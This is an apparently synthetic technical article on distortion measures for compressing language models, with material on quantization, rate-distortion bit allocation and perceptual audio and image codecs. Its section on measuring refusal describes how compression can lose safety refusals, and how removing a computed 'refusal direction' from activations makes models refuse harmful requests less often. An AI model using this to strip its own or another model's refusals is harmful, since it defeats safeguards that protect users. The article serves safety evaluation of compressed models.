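# Distortion measures for model compression that preserve safety-relevant behavior

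## What model compression changes, and the behavior at stake

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. For large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, it usually means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits or deleting some of them. The compressed model computes something slightly different from the original, and whoever compresses it has to decide which differences are tolerable. A distortion measure makes this decision explicit by assigning a penalty to the difference between the original and its compressed copy. Compression then becomes a search for the copy with the lowest penalty at a given size.

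The usual measures count errors in the model's numbers or in its predictions of ordinary text. But developers also train chat models to behave safely, above all to refuse harmful requests, and compression can change that behavior too. The matter is a practical one, since people who run a chat model on their own phone or laptop mostly use a copy with 4-bit weights, while the developer tested the original, as Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

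### The numbers inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is common in safety tests because it removes chance from the reply.

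Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in large matrices, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes a standard layer as having seven. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The hardware has to read the weights from memory for every token the model generates, so using fewer bits per weight often makes the model faster as well as smaller.

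Activations are the model's intermediate results, a list of numbers for each token at each layer. Each of the seven weight matrices W turns incoming activations X into outgoing activations Y = XWᵀ. The activations depend on the text, while the weights are the same for every prompt.

The key-value cache stores activations from attention, the part of a layer that lets one token draw on earlier ones. Attention computes a "key" and a "value" vector for every token, and the software keeps these in memory to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations the hardware serves at once. For long texts it can take up more memory than the weights, so operators compress it as well. This leaves the weights unchanged, but Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) explain in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that it adds rounding error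 to every attention score.

### Rounding to a shared grid

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits by rounding it to a small set of values. A simple version takes a group of weights, finds the largest magnitude among them and derives one scale for the whole group, s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1), where b is the number of bits. Dividing a weight by s and rounding gives the integer to store, and multiplying that integer by s gives back an approximate weight. At 4 bits the divisor is 7. For the four weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.04 the scale comes to 0.10:

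| Original weight | Stored integer | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

The last column is the rounding error E, the compressed weights minus the original ones. If the first weight were 2.80, the scale would rise to 0.40, −0.32 would round to −0.40, and both 0.18 and 0.04 would round to zero. The large weight would have no error, but the error in the other three, whose original values are unchanged, would make the sum of squared errors about seventeen times what it was.

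A value like 2.80 is an outlier, and outliers are the main obstacle to 4-bit quantization. Jokar measures their effect by the crest factor, which is the largest magnitude in a group divided by the group's root mean square. Rounding noise, relative to the signal, grows with the square of the crest factor. A group whose values all have the same magnitude has a crest factor of 1. Jokar gives an example of sixteen weights in which one is several times larger than the rest. Its crest factor is 3.7, close to the maximum of 4 for a group that size. Activations have worse outliers than weights do.

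Clipping the outliers would be a poor remedy because the model depends on them. Jokar cites 2022 work by Dettmers and colleagues in which zeroing the outlier dimensions degraded a model far more than zeroing the same number of random dimensions. Many research methods instead multiply the weights and activations by a matching pair of matrices. The matrices cancel out in the layer's output, but they spread the outlier's magnitude across its group before rounding.

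Smaller groups also help, because each outlier then affects fewer other values. *M2XFP* (2026) gives 64 or 128 values as typical sizes, but newer 4-bit formats use smaller groups. According to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 values and NVFP4 one for every 16. These formats also space their values unevenly. NVIDIA lists the possible magnitudes in NVFP4 as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Smaller groups need more storage, though. An 8-bit scale for every 32 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which brings MXFP4's rate, the number of bits it uses per weight, to 4.25. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) points out that a single outlier still dominates the scale in a block of 32, so the other values lose precision.

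### Pruning, calibration data and training

Pruning removes weights or sets them to zero, whereas quantization rounds them. Unstructured pruning zeroes the individual weights that seem to matter least. Structured pruning removes whole channels, neurons or attention heads. The choice depends largely on hardware. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) explains that scattered zeros allow a high degree of pruning but run inefficiently, while removing whole channels leaves regular matrices that a chip can process in parallel. Semi-structured pruning is a compromise that places zeros in a pattern the hardware can exploit. *UniComp* (2026) names SparseGPT and Wanda, which do unstructured and semi-structured pruning, as the leading examples of the most widespread approach. It also cites a large comparison in which quantization generally did better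 than pruning on multiple-choice knowledge tests.

Almost all of these methods need calibration data, a small sample of text to run through the original model. The resulting activations indicate where errors would do the most harm, and the method uses them to set its scales or choose what to remove. GPTQ and AWQ, two quantization methods that recur in the safety literature, both work this way. GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining columns to offset the error so far. AWQ gives more importance to errors in input channels with large activations.

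So the calibration sample should resemble the text the model will process in use, as *Frequency Matters* (2026) recommends. Random variation between samples also matters. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared GPTQ with AWQ using the same calibration sample for both, and repeated the comparison with five different draws. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the draw changed which method scored higher.

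Post-training quantization, the approach described so far, compresses a finished model and is popular because it takes little compute. Quantization-aware training instead includes the rounding in training. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup. The training software keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights, rounds it for each forward pass so that the loss reflects the rounded model, and applies the updates to the master copy. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would stall learning, so the backward pass treats rounding as if it changed nothing.

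OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an example of quantization during training. OpenAI post-trained both models with most of their weights in MXFP4, and the larger one, with 116.8 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 GiB where 16-bit weights would need about 218 GiB. The models also learned to refuse during this stage, while their weights were being rounded. When a model is instead compressed after training, refusal training is already over, and a third party often does the rounding.

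### Putting a cost on the difference

The simplest distortion measure is the squared error in the weights, which is the sum of the squared entries of E. For the four weights in the table, it is 0.0024. This measure treats every weight alike, regardless of how the weight affects the model's behavior.

The squared error in a layer's output is a better guide, and it depends on the activations that the weights multiply. If the input to the four weights is (1, 1, 1, 1), the errors cancel: 0 + 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0. If it is (1, 1, 1, −1), they add up to 0.08. Summed over a calibration sample X, the squared output error for one row of weights is E′HE, where E is the row's error written as a column, E′ is its transpose and H = X′X. The matrix H, called the sensitivity matrix here, determines how much each direction of error counts. Changing H changes which errors the compression avoids, so most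 proposals for a different distortion measure amount to choosing a different H.

The third common measure, KL divergence, uses only the model's final output. It compares the original's next-token probabilities, P, with the compressed model's, Q, by summing P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)) over every token t in the vocabulary. The result, in nats, is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (Tseng, Sun and De Sa, 2026) treats a low average KL divergence as the goal of quantization. Finding the rounding that minimizes it is intractable, so most algorithms instead minimize the error in each layer's output. Tseng and colleagues consider this a poor substitute because it ignores how later layers affect that error.

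A small KL divergence can accompany a change from refusing to answering, while a much larger one can leave the refusal in place. Suppose the original model gives 52% to a token that opens a refusal and 48% to one that opens an answer. A build, meaning one particular compressed copy, that swaps these probabilities diverges by only 0.003 nats at that point, yet under greedy decoding it begins to answer where the original began to refuse. Another build lowers the probability of a refusal opening from 99% to 90% and gives the difference to the answer. It diverges by 0.071 nats, more than twenty times as much, but its reply still opens with a refusal. KL divergence also doesn't show which way a build has moved. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nikolić and colleagues that it tracks the volume of disagreement rather than its direction.

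The usual check on a compressed model is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a reference text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten. Perplexity is popular because it needs no labels, works on any text, and gives a single number for ranking methods. Xu and colleagues report that work on compressing the key-value cache relies almost exclusively on perplexity, task accuracy and speed.

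Perplexity is weak evidence that two models behave alike. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) distinguish capability metrics, which score a model against a text or an answer key, from distance metrics, which compare it with its original. Perplexity and accuracy are capability metrics, and in both, opposite changes cancel. If a compressed model doubles the probability of one token in the reference text and halves that of another, its perplexity does not change, but KL divergence reflects both changes. Dutta and colleagues found the same cancellation in test answers. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

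### Refusal and how researchers measure it

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an aligned model by training it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In the compression literature, safety-relevant behavior mostly means this refusal. Xu and colleagues write, "Refusal is a behavior, not a likelihood," because a compressed model can predict harmless text very well and still comply with a harmful request that the original model would have refused.

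*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses a fairly typical set of safety tests. They cover refusal of plainly harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusal), truthfulness and social bias. Each test uses a two-way label, such as refusal or compliance. The tests leave out privacy leaks, long manipulative conversations and languages other than English, and many studies cover less.

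Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs a separate test because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts. XSTest, a commonly used benchmark, includes 250 safe prompts for this purpose.

A refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of prompts that a model refuses. The hard part is deciding what counts as a refusal. The older method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It takes little compute, but it misses unusually worded refusals and counts replies that apologize and then comply as refusals. Most recent studies use a second language model to judge the reply alongside the request. Two judges can still label the same reply differently. When Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 replies, 89.9% of its labels matched the first judge's.

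Comparing two refusal rates can hide changes that cancel out, just as comparing two accuracies can. Suppose that, out of a hundred prompts, a compressed model answers six that the original refused and refuses four that the original answered. Ten prompts have flipped, but the refusal rate has fallen by only two percentage points.

Some researchers look for refusal inside the model as well. The standard tool comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction, just before the reply. At each layer and token position they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one mean from the other:

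r = mean(activations on harmful prompts) − mean(activations on harmless prompts)

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that most affected refusal on a separate validation set while otherwise changing the model's behavior little. That vector is the refusal direction, r. Adding it to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, such as one for three health benefits of yoga, and removing it made the model refuse harmful requests less often. They found this in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Researchers studying compression can therefore measure refusal without reading replies, by comparing the projection of an activation onto r, a single number, before and after rounding.

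A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each bring about refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. Compression can also change the token position that yields the best direction. In the models that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) examined in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, this position changed in most cases after pruning but never after quantization.

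There are three positions on whether a distortion measure should weight errors by their effect on safety. The first is that it need not, because a compressed model whose whole output distribution stays close enough to the original's will keep its refusals along with its other behavior. The second is that the measure should penalize errors that disturb safety behavior more heavily than other errors. Those who hold the third position doubt that any such measure can establish that a compressed model has kept its safety behavior, and would test every compressed model's behavior directly.

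## How rate-distortion theory spends bits when some errors matter more

The theory of lossy compression has allowed some errors to count more than others from the start. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, observed that a continuous signal such as a sound wave would take infinitely many bits to transmit exactly, so he asked how many bits it takes to stay within some tolerance. His answer requires a function ρ(x, y) that measures how undesirable it is to receive y when the sender transmitted x. He left the choice of function open, and his examples include the squared error, a squared error with a different weight for each frequency and, for speech, the fraction of words that a listener misunderstands. He had no formula for that fraction, but thought that experiments could in principle determine it. The fraction of prompts that a compressed model refuses and its original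 answers, or the reverse, would be a measure of the same kind.

Rate-distortion theory grew out of the work of Shannon, who returned to the subject in 1959. It gives the lowest distortion any code can reach with a given number of bits and shows how to divide those bits when some errors matter more than others.

### The fewest bits for a given distortion

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per value at which some code keeps the average distortion at or below D. For a random value X and its reconstruction X̂, it is

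R(D) = min I(X; X̂),

where the minimum runs over all ways of producing X̂ from X with an average distortion of at most D. The quantity I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reconstruction reveals about the original. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, work out the function for a normally distributed value with variance σ² under squared error:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D ≤ σ², and 0 otherwise.

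Solving for D gives D = σ² · 2^(−2R), so each additional bit divides the squared error by four. With no bits, the decoder can only output the mean, and the error is σ². At 4 bits, the limit is σ²/256. Rounding each value separately does not reach these limits. For example, rounding to one of two levels gives an error of 0.363σ², whereas the limit at one bit is 0.25σ². Only codes that describe many values together come close to the limit.

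Rate-distortion theory requires a distortion measure. Conzelmann and Bamler (2025), in *Reducing Storage of Pretrained Neural Networks by Rate-Constrained Quantization and Entropy Coding*, point out that compressing a weight matrix is not a well-defined problem until one specifies how to measure the error. If the measure is poor, the theory still yields an optimal code, but for the wrong goal. For example, Cover and Thomas mention that a speech recording shifted slightly in time has a large squared error but sounds almost the same.

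The theory also measures distortion as an average. Cover and Thomas define the distortion of a sequence as the mean distortion of its symbols and note that their results do not directly apply to the maximum. An average can stay low while a few cases go badly wrong, which is a concern for behaviors like refusal that only a small share of prompts require.

### Dividing a budget by importance

Suppose a compressor has to store many components, which could be single weights, groups of weights or directions in a matrix. Component i has variance σ_i² and importance w_i, and it receives b_i bits. Its squared error is roughly c·σ_i²·2^(−2b_i), with the same constant c for every component, so the total weighted distortion is

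D = Σ w_i · c · σ_i² · 2^(−2b_i).

The budget fixes the average number of bits, b̄. *SPECTRA* (2026), a paper on compressing the key-value cache, gives a short derivation of the best division and credits the result to Huang and Schultheiss (1963). It uses variances alone, but an importance weight simply multiplies the variance. Adding the budget constraint with a multiplier λ and setting the derivative with respect to b_i to zero gives

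2 ln 2 · c · w_i · σ_i² · 2^(−2b_i) = λ.

The left side is the rate at which extra bits for component i reduce the distortion. If it were larger for one component than for another, moving bits between them would lower the total. At the optimum, therefore, w_i·σ_i²·2^(−2b_i) has the same value θ for every component. Solving for b_i and using the budget to eliminate θ gives

b_i = b̄ + ½ log₂(w_i σ_i² / G),

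where G is the geometric mean of all the products w_j σ_j². A component that matters four times as much gets one more bit. Because of the logarithm, even a component that matters a million times as much gets only about ten more.

The formula can produce a negative number of bits, which is impossible. In the example below, four components share a budget of one bit each on average, and c is 1:

| w_i σ_i² | Bits from the formula | Bits after correction | Weighted distortion left |
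|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.52 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.52 |
| 1/16 | −2 | 0 | 0.06 |

The correction sets the last component to zero bits and applies the formula again to the other three. The total distortion is 7.6, compared with 21.0 if every component gets one bit. This procedure is called reverse water-filling, and θ, which is 2.52 here, is the water level. Components whose weighted variance is above θ get just enough bits to reduce their distortion to θ, and those below it get none.

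A component that receives zero bits is replaced by its mean, which for a zero-mean weight amounts to pruning. *SPECTRA* shows this effect in the attention keys of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where a budget of one bit per value left about 768 of 1,024 dimensions in use. Underestimating a component's importance can therefore remove it entirely, whereas a smaller underestimate would only have made it less precise.

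### When one weight in a hundred matters most

Suppose all of a model's weights have the same variance, errors in 1% of them count 100 times as much as errors in the rest, and the budget averages 4 bits per weight. The geometric mean of the importances is 100^0.01, or about 1.047. The important 1% get 4 + ½ log₂(100/1.047) = 7.29 bits each, and the others get 3.97. Compared with giving every weight 4 bits, this reduces the squared error in the important weights about 95-fold and raises it elsewhere by about 5%. The average weighted distortion drops from 1.99 to 1.05, in units of 2^−8 times the variance.

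The next table gives the total for several mistaken allocations as well. In each row the true importance is still 100.

| Allocation | Bits for the chosen 1% | Bits for the rest | Total weighted distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bits | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.99 |
| Right 1%, importance set to 100 | 7.29 | 3.97 | 1.05 |
| Right 1%, importance set to 10 | 5.64 | 3.98 | 1.12 |
| Right 1%, importance set to 1,000 | 8.93 | 3.95 | 1.06 |
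| Half of the chosen 1% right | 7.29 | 3.97 | 1.56 |
| Wrong 1% | 7.29 | 3.97 | 2.07 |

The gain depends much more on identifying the important weights than on estimating how important they are. Misjudging their importance by a factor of ten in either direction loses little of the gain. Protecting the wrong weights loses all of it and leaves the model slightly worse off than equal bits would, because it takes bits away from the weights that matter. However, protection beats equal bits once only about 8% of the chosen weights are the right ones, compared with the 1% that a random choice would get right.

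*RateQuant* (2026) divides bits among the attention heads of the key-value cache. It uses the ratio of the importances' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean to predict the gain before quantizing anything. In this example the ratio is 1.99/1.047, or 1.9, which equals the improvement for the right 1%. But the prediction assumes the importances are correct, so it would also be 1.9 for the wrong 1%, where the distortion rises.

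In a real layer, errors in different weights interact, so the importances form a sensitivity matrix H, and the formula applies along its eigenvectors. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) treats quantizing a language model's weights as this type of problem, with H taken from the covariance of the activations. GPTQ gives every coordinate the same rate, and *WaterSIC* (2026) shows that in theory this can leave it arbitrarily far from the optimum. The WaterSIC algorithm approximates water-filling by combining GPTQ with a particular choice of scales and with entropy coding, which gives frequent values shorter codes. It comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the theoretical limit.

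Ordentlich and Polyanskiy found that, on the actual activations of Llama-3-8B, GPTQ with a random rotation of the coordinates came within about 0.1 bits of WaterSIC, depending on the type of layer. A better division of bits can therefore gain little more at high rates with the usual H.

### From signals to networks

Shannon's theory describes a source that keeps producing messages, but a developer compresses one finished model. In *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019) apply the theory to this case by treating the weights as a random draw from a distribution of possible trained models. The rate is the length of the code for the weights. The distortion is the difference between the outputs of the original and compressed models, averaged over inputs. They use the squared difference for a model that predicts numbers, and the KL divergence or a similar distance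 for one that predicts probabilities.

For a linear model with normally distributed weights and uncorrelated inputs, they derive the rate-distortion function exactly. The solution is a weighted water-filling in which the variance of each input serves as the importance of its weight. A weight that multiplies a nearly constant input can tolerate a large error. Deeper networks have no such exact solution, so Gao and colleagues approximate the change in output by its first-order expansion around the original weights w. With ŵ for the compressed weights, the distortion becomes

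d(w, ŵ) ≈ (w − ŵ)′ I_w (w − ŵ),

which is the cost E′HE again, with a "weight importance matrix" I_w in the place of H. For models that output numbers, I_w is the average of ∇f ∇f′, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For models that output probabilities, each outcome's contribution is also divided by its probability.

The KL divergence in either direction, the Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence all give the same matrix, so for small errors the choice among them hardly matters. The choice of inputs matters more, because I_w is an average over them. If one input in a thousand is a harmful request, the gradients on harmful requests make up about a thousandth of the average, unless they are unusually large.

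Gao and colleagues tested the measure on small image classifiers, keeping only the diagonal of I_w to make the computation feasible. Pruning and quantization guided by the measure gave a lower test loss than plain squared error in the weights at every compression ratio, and usually a higher accuracy. The researchers also compared two ways of using labeled data. One averages the change in the loss, and the other squares the change before averaging, a difference much like the one between capability metrics and distance metrics. They prefer squaring because they think a compression method should be rated by how closely it reproduces the original model. The squared version also performed better in their experiments once they included second-order terms.

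Gao and colleagues' theory concerns long sequences of models drawn from a known distribution, so it does not give a guarantee for any particular model. They acknowledge this, and their practical method keeps the theory's objective but drops the average over models.

In *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, Isik, Weissman and No (2022) found that a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, fits the weights of four pretrained image classifiers better than a normal distribution does. Their distortion measure is the absolute error in the weights, after dividing each layer by its norm. They prove that for fully connected networks this error bounds the change in output, even when every layer is compressed. The rate-distortion function for a Laplace distribution with parameter λ is R(D) = −log(λD), and in the optimal reconstruction a fraction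 λ²D² of the weights is exactly zero. They justify pruning on the grounds that a compression method that never produces zeros cannot be optimal under this measure.

The formula also indicates how much pruning to expect. Since λD equals 2^(−R) when R is in bits, the fraction of zeros is 2^(−2R), which is 25% at one bit per weight, 6% at two bits and 0.4% at four. At the rates common for chat models, the argument supports very little pruning.

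Isik and colleagues built an algorithm, SuRP, that starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adds the largest remaining positive and negative ones. An ImageNet classifier with 90% of its weights removed this way had 73.95% accuracy, compared with 73.90% for the best competing method. They measured only accuracy and warn that compression may affect other properties, such as fairness. Their distortion measure would give little protection against that, because within a layer it counts equal errors in any two weights equally, whatever those weights do. Conzelmann and Bamler instead measure the squared error in each layer's output and add the length of the entropy-coded weights to the objective. On image classifiers, their bit rate was 20–40% lower than that of NNCodec, the reference software for an international standard on network compression, at the same performance.

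### Radio, a water-filling method for language models

Young (2025), in *Radio*, applies the bit-allocation formula directly to language models. The goal is to minimize the expected squared change in the model's final output for a chosen average number of bits. The method divides each weight matrix into groups of rows and columns, and then repeats the following steps:

1. It runs a small batch of web text through the current version of the model and computes how strongly the output responds to the weights in each group. The mean squared gradient of group n, G_n², serves as the group's importance.
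2. It assigns the group B_n = ½ log₂(2 ln 2 · G_n² S_n² / V) bits, where S_n² is the variance of the group's weights. Values below 0 become 0, and values above 8 become 8.
3. It adds up the bits and raises V if the model is over budget or lowers it if there are bits to spare. Apart from a constant factor, V is the water level.
4. It quantizes the weights at the new bit depths, with finer steps where weights are most common, and adjusts each layer's bias term to cancel the average error.

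The repetition is necessary because rounding changes the gradients and therefore the best allocation. Young found that the bit depths settle after about 20 iterations. Compressing Llama 2 7B took 47 minutes on one A100 processor, compared with 10 minutes for GPTQ.

At 3 bits per weight, Radio gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 6.04 on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 5.47 for the original model and 6.75 for GPTQ with groups of 256 weights. Other recent methods came closer to Radio or beat it. On C4, the web text Young used for calibration, Radio's perplexity was 8.04, while OmniQuant and SqueezeLLM reached 7.75 and 7.72. Radio's lead was clearest at very low rates. At 2.8 bits, its WikiText2 perplexity was 6.21, compared with 9.14 for the best version of OWQ, a method that keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits and stores the rest at 2.

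Young also added Radio's components one at a time, which separates the effect of the allocation from the rest. For OPT-1.3B, an older model with a C4 perplexity of 16.07 at full precision, the results were:

| Method | Perplexity at 4 bits | Perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest value | 24.51 | about 4,200 |
| With better step sizes | 16.98 | 21.64 |
| With unequal bit depths | 16.29 | 18.48 |
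| With finer steps for common weights | 16.22 | 16.86 |

Better step sizes account for most of the improvement. Unequal bit depths then close about three quarters of the remaining gap to the original model at 4 bits and somewhat more than half at 3 bits. This is a real gain from a formula that dates from the 1960s, though at 4 bits it amounts to 0.69 points of perplexity.

The same experiments add to the evidence that perplexity is a weak guide. For Llama 2 70B at 3 bits, simple rounding gave a WikiText2 perplexity of 3.98 and GPTQ gave 4.00, but the rounded model solved 6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and the GPTQ model solved 46%. Perplexity on C4 did separate them, at 11.06 and 6.21, so whether the damage was visible depended on the reference text. Young did not test refusal. Since G_n² reflects the effect on web text, weights that matter mainly for refusing harmful requests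 would get extra bits only to the extent that they also affect the model's predictions of ordinary pages.

### When the right measure is unknown

Niesen, Shah and Wornell (2007), in *Source Coding with Mismatched Distortion Measures*, study codes designed for one distortion measure when users care about another. Their main example is image compression, where any model of human vision is only an approximation. They look for the highest distortion under the users' measure among all codes that have a given rate and keep distortion at or below D under the design measure. This worst case is the best guarantee that the design measure alone can give.

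In one example, the code stores pairs of independent, normally distributed values. The design measure is the total squared error, D, and the true measure multiplies the two squared errors by a and b, with a the larger. A code exactly at the rate-distortion limit has to spread its error evenly, so its true distortion is D(a + b)/2. A code that uses more bits than it needs for D can spread its error unevenly, and most of the error may fall on the value that matters more. The guaranteed upper bound on true distortion therefore rises toward aD. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the bound rises from 1.25D to 2D, and it passes 90% of 2D once the code uses 0.72 bits per pair more than the minimum.

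All practical quantizers have such slack. In the example with the important 1%, a model with an average squared error of D has a weighted distortion of 1.99D if the errors are spread evenly, but 100D, about fifty times as much, if they all fall on the important weights. Some mismatches are even worse. Niesen and colleagues show that when values have no upper limit, a code designed for squared error can have an arbitrarily large distortion if the true measure is the fourth power of the error.

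An engineer who cannot name the right measure may still be able to list candidates. One can then choose the code whose largest distortion over the whole class of measures, Γ, is as small as possible:

min over codes of max over ρ in Γ of E[ρ(X, X̂)].

Niesen and colleagues, who trace this problem to Csiszár and Körner (1981) and to Dembo and Weissman (2003), consider a designer who must choose one distortion measure to design for and wants the resulting code to do well under every candidate measure. They also propose a second criterion, which subtracts from each distortion the lowest value any code could reach under that measure. This prevents a measure under which every code does badly from dominating the choice.

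The loss from such caution depends on the size of the class. Suppose the weights of the earlier example fall into 100 equal groups, one of which contains the important 1%, and the engineer has narrowed the search to ten groups. The allocation that minimizes the worst-case distortion gives those ten groups 5.55 bits per weight and the other ninety 3.83. The total weighted distortion is then 1.27 whichever of the ten is important, so the engineer keeps about three quarters of the gain available to someone who knows the right group. If any of the 100 groups could be the important one, the best allocation is 4 bits for every weight, with a worst-case distortion of 1.99.

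## How audio and image codecs learned which errors people notice

A codec is a program that compresses sound or images and restores them. Codec designers could work out the right distortion measure by playing recordings and showing pictures to people and recording which errors they noticed. In *Signal Compression Based on Models of Human Perception*, Jayant, Johnston and Safranek argue that because a person is usually the final judge of speech, music and images, compression should minimize the distortion people perceive, even though the mean squared difference is easier to work with.

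### Equal noise, unequal sound

A demonstration at an Audio Engineering Society convention in October 1993 showed that two versions of the same music can have equal squared error but sound very different. The audience heard a short piece of music, then the same piece with noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.6 dB, meaning the noise had about 1/23 of the music's power. Harley reports in *Robert Harley on Noise/Mask Ratios* that this version sounded grossly distorted. A third version had the same ratio, but its noise was virtually inaudible. Slaney (2025), in *13dB Miracle*, credits the example to James Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg, two pioneers of audio coding.

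The bad noisy version had noise at a constant level, spread evenly over all frequencies, while the noise in the good one was strong only at the frequencies and moments where the music was strong too. A loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in frequency or time inaudible, an effect called masking. Squared error adds up the energy of the noise wherever it falls, so it is the same for both versions.

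### Inside a perceptual audio encoder

Johnston (1988), in *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria*, describes an encoder that puts noise where the music will mask it. For each block of 2,048 samples, or 64 milliseconds of sound, the encoder estimates how much noise a listener would fail to hear:

1. It converts the block to a spectrum and adds up the energy in each of about 25 critical bands. These are the frequency ranges within which the ear blends sounds together. The lowest is 100 Hz wide and the highest 3,500 Hz.
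2. It spreads some of each band's energy into the neighboring bands, because a loud sound also masks sounds a little above and below its own frequency.
3. It lowers the result by an offset that depends on the type of sound. Noise hides a tone much better than a tone hides noise. The offset in band i is α(14.5 + i) + (1 − α)·5.5 dB, where α runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a pure tone.
4. It compares the result with the quietest sound that people can hear in that band in silence, and keeps the higher of the two.

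A band's masking threshold is the most noise it can hide. The encoder derives its rounding steps from these thresholds, so a band that can hide more noise gets coarser steps. If the block then takes too many bits, the encoder multiplies all the thresholds by a common factor and encodes the block again. This factor plays the same role as the water level in reverse water-filling, setting the total amount of noise while the thresholds determine how it is distributed across bands.

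The international MPEG audio standard, adopted in 1992, works on the same principle. Its most complex version, Layer III, became known as MP3. Pan (1995), in *A Tutorial on MPEG/Audio Compression*, explains how the two simpler versions assign bits. The encoder splits the sound into 32 bands and computes a signal-to-mask ratio (SMR) for each, which is the distance in decibels from the signal down to the masking threshold. With m bits, rounding gives a signal-to-noise ratio SNR(m). Noll (2000), in *MPEG Digital Audio Coding Standards*, defines the noise-to-mask ratio as

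NMR(m) = SMR − SNR(m).

The noise is inaudible when this number is negative. The encoder repeatedly gives more bits to the band where the noise is most audible, until no bits are left.

A small example shows the effect. One band contains a pure tone in critical band 10, near 1,170 Hz, so Johnston's offset gives it an SMR of 24.5 dB. A second contains noise, with an SMR of 5.5 dB. A third contains a sound so faint next to its neighbors that it lies 10 dB below the threshold. Each bit adds about 6 dB to the signal-to-noise ratio, the approximation in Cilano (1995), in *The Encoding Process*, and there are six bits to divide:

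| Band | SMR (dB) | NMR with 2 bits each (dB) | Bits after allocation | NMR after allocation (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 24.5 | +12.5 | 5 | −5.5 |
| Noise | 5.5 | −6.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Faint sound | −10 | −22 | 0 | −10 |

With equal bits, listeners would hear rounding error around the tone. After the allocation they should hear none, even though the encoder has dropped the faint sound. If the tone and the noise carry the same energy and the faint sound carries far less, the allocation roughly doubles the total squared error.

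Consumer recorders of the time kept noise below the masking threshold on average. Mitchell, in *Peter W. Mitchell on Noise/Mask Ratios*, reports average noise-to-mask ratios of −8 dB for a MiniDisc deck and −12 dB for a Digital Compact Cassette recorder. But he warns that some of the worst flaws in such codecs are momentary errors at the start of sudden sounds, which an average can hide.

### JPEG's table of step sizes

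JPEG, the image standard published in 1992, uses a simpler form of weighting. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, which range from uniform gray to fine detail. The encoder divides each pattern's amplitude by a step size from an 8-by-8 table and rounds the result. People see gradual changes in brightness better than fine detail, so the steps are larger for finer patterns.

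The standard includes an example table for brightness. Here are four of its 64 entries, applied to an amplitude of 45:

| Pattern | Step | Stored integer | Restored amplitude | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gray | 16 | 3 | 48 | 38 |
| Slowest horizontal change | 11 | 4 | 44 | 81 |
| Fastest horizontal change | 61 | 1 | 61 | 2.6 |
| Fastest change in both directions | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

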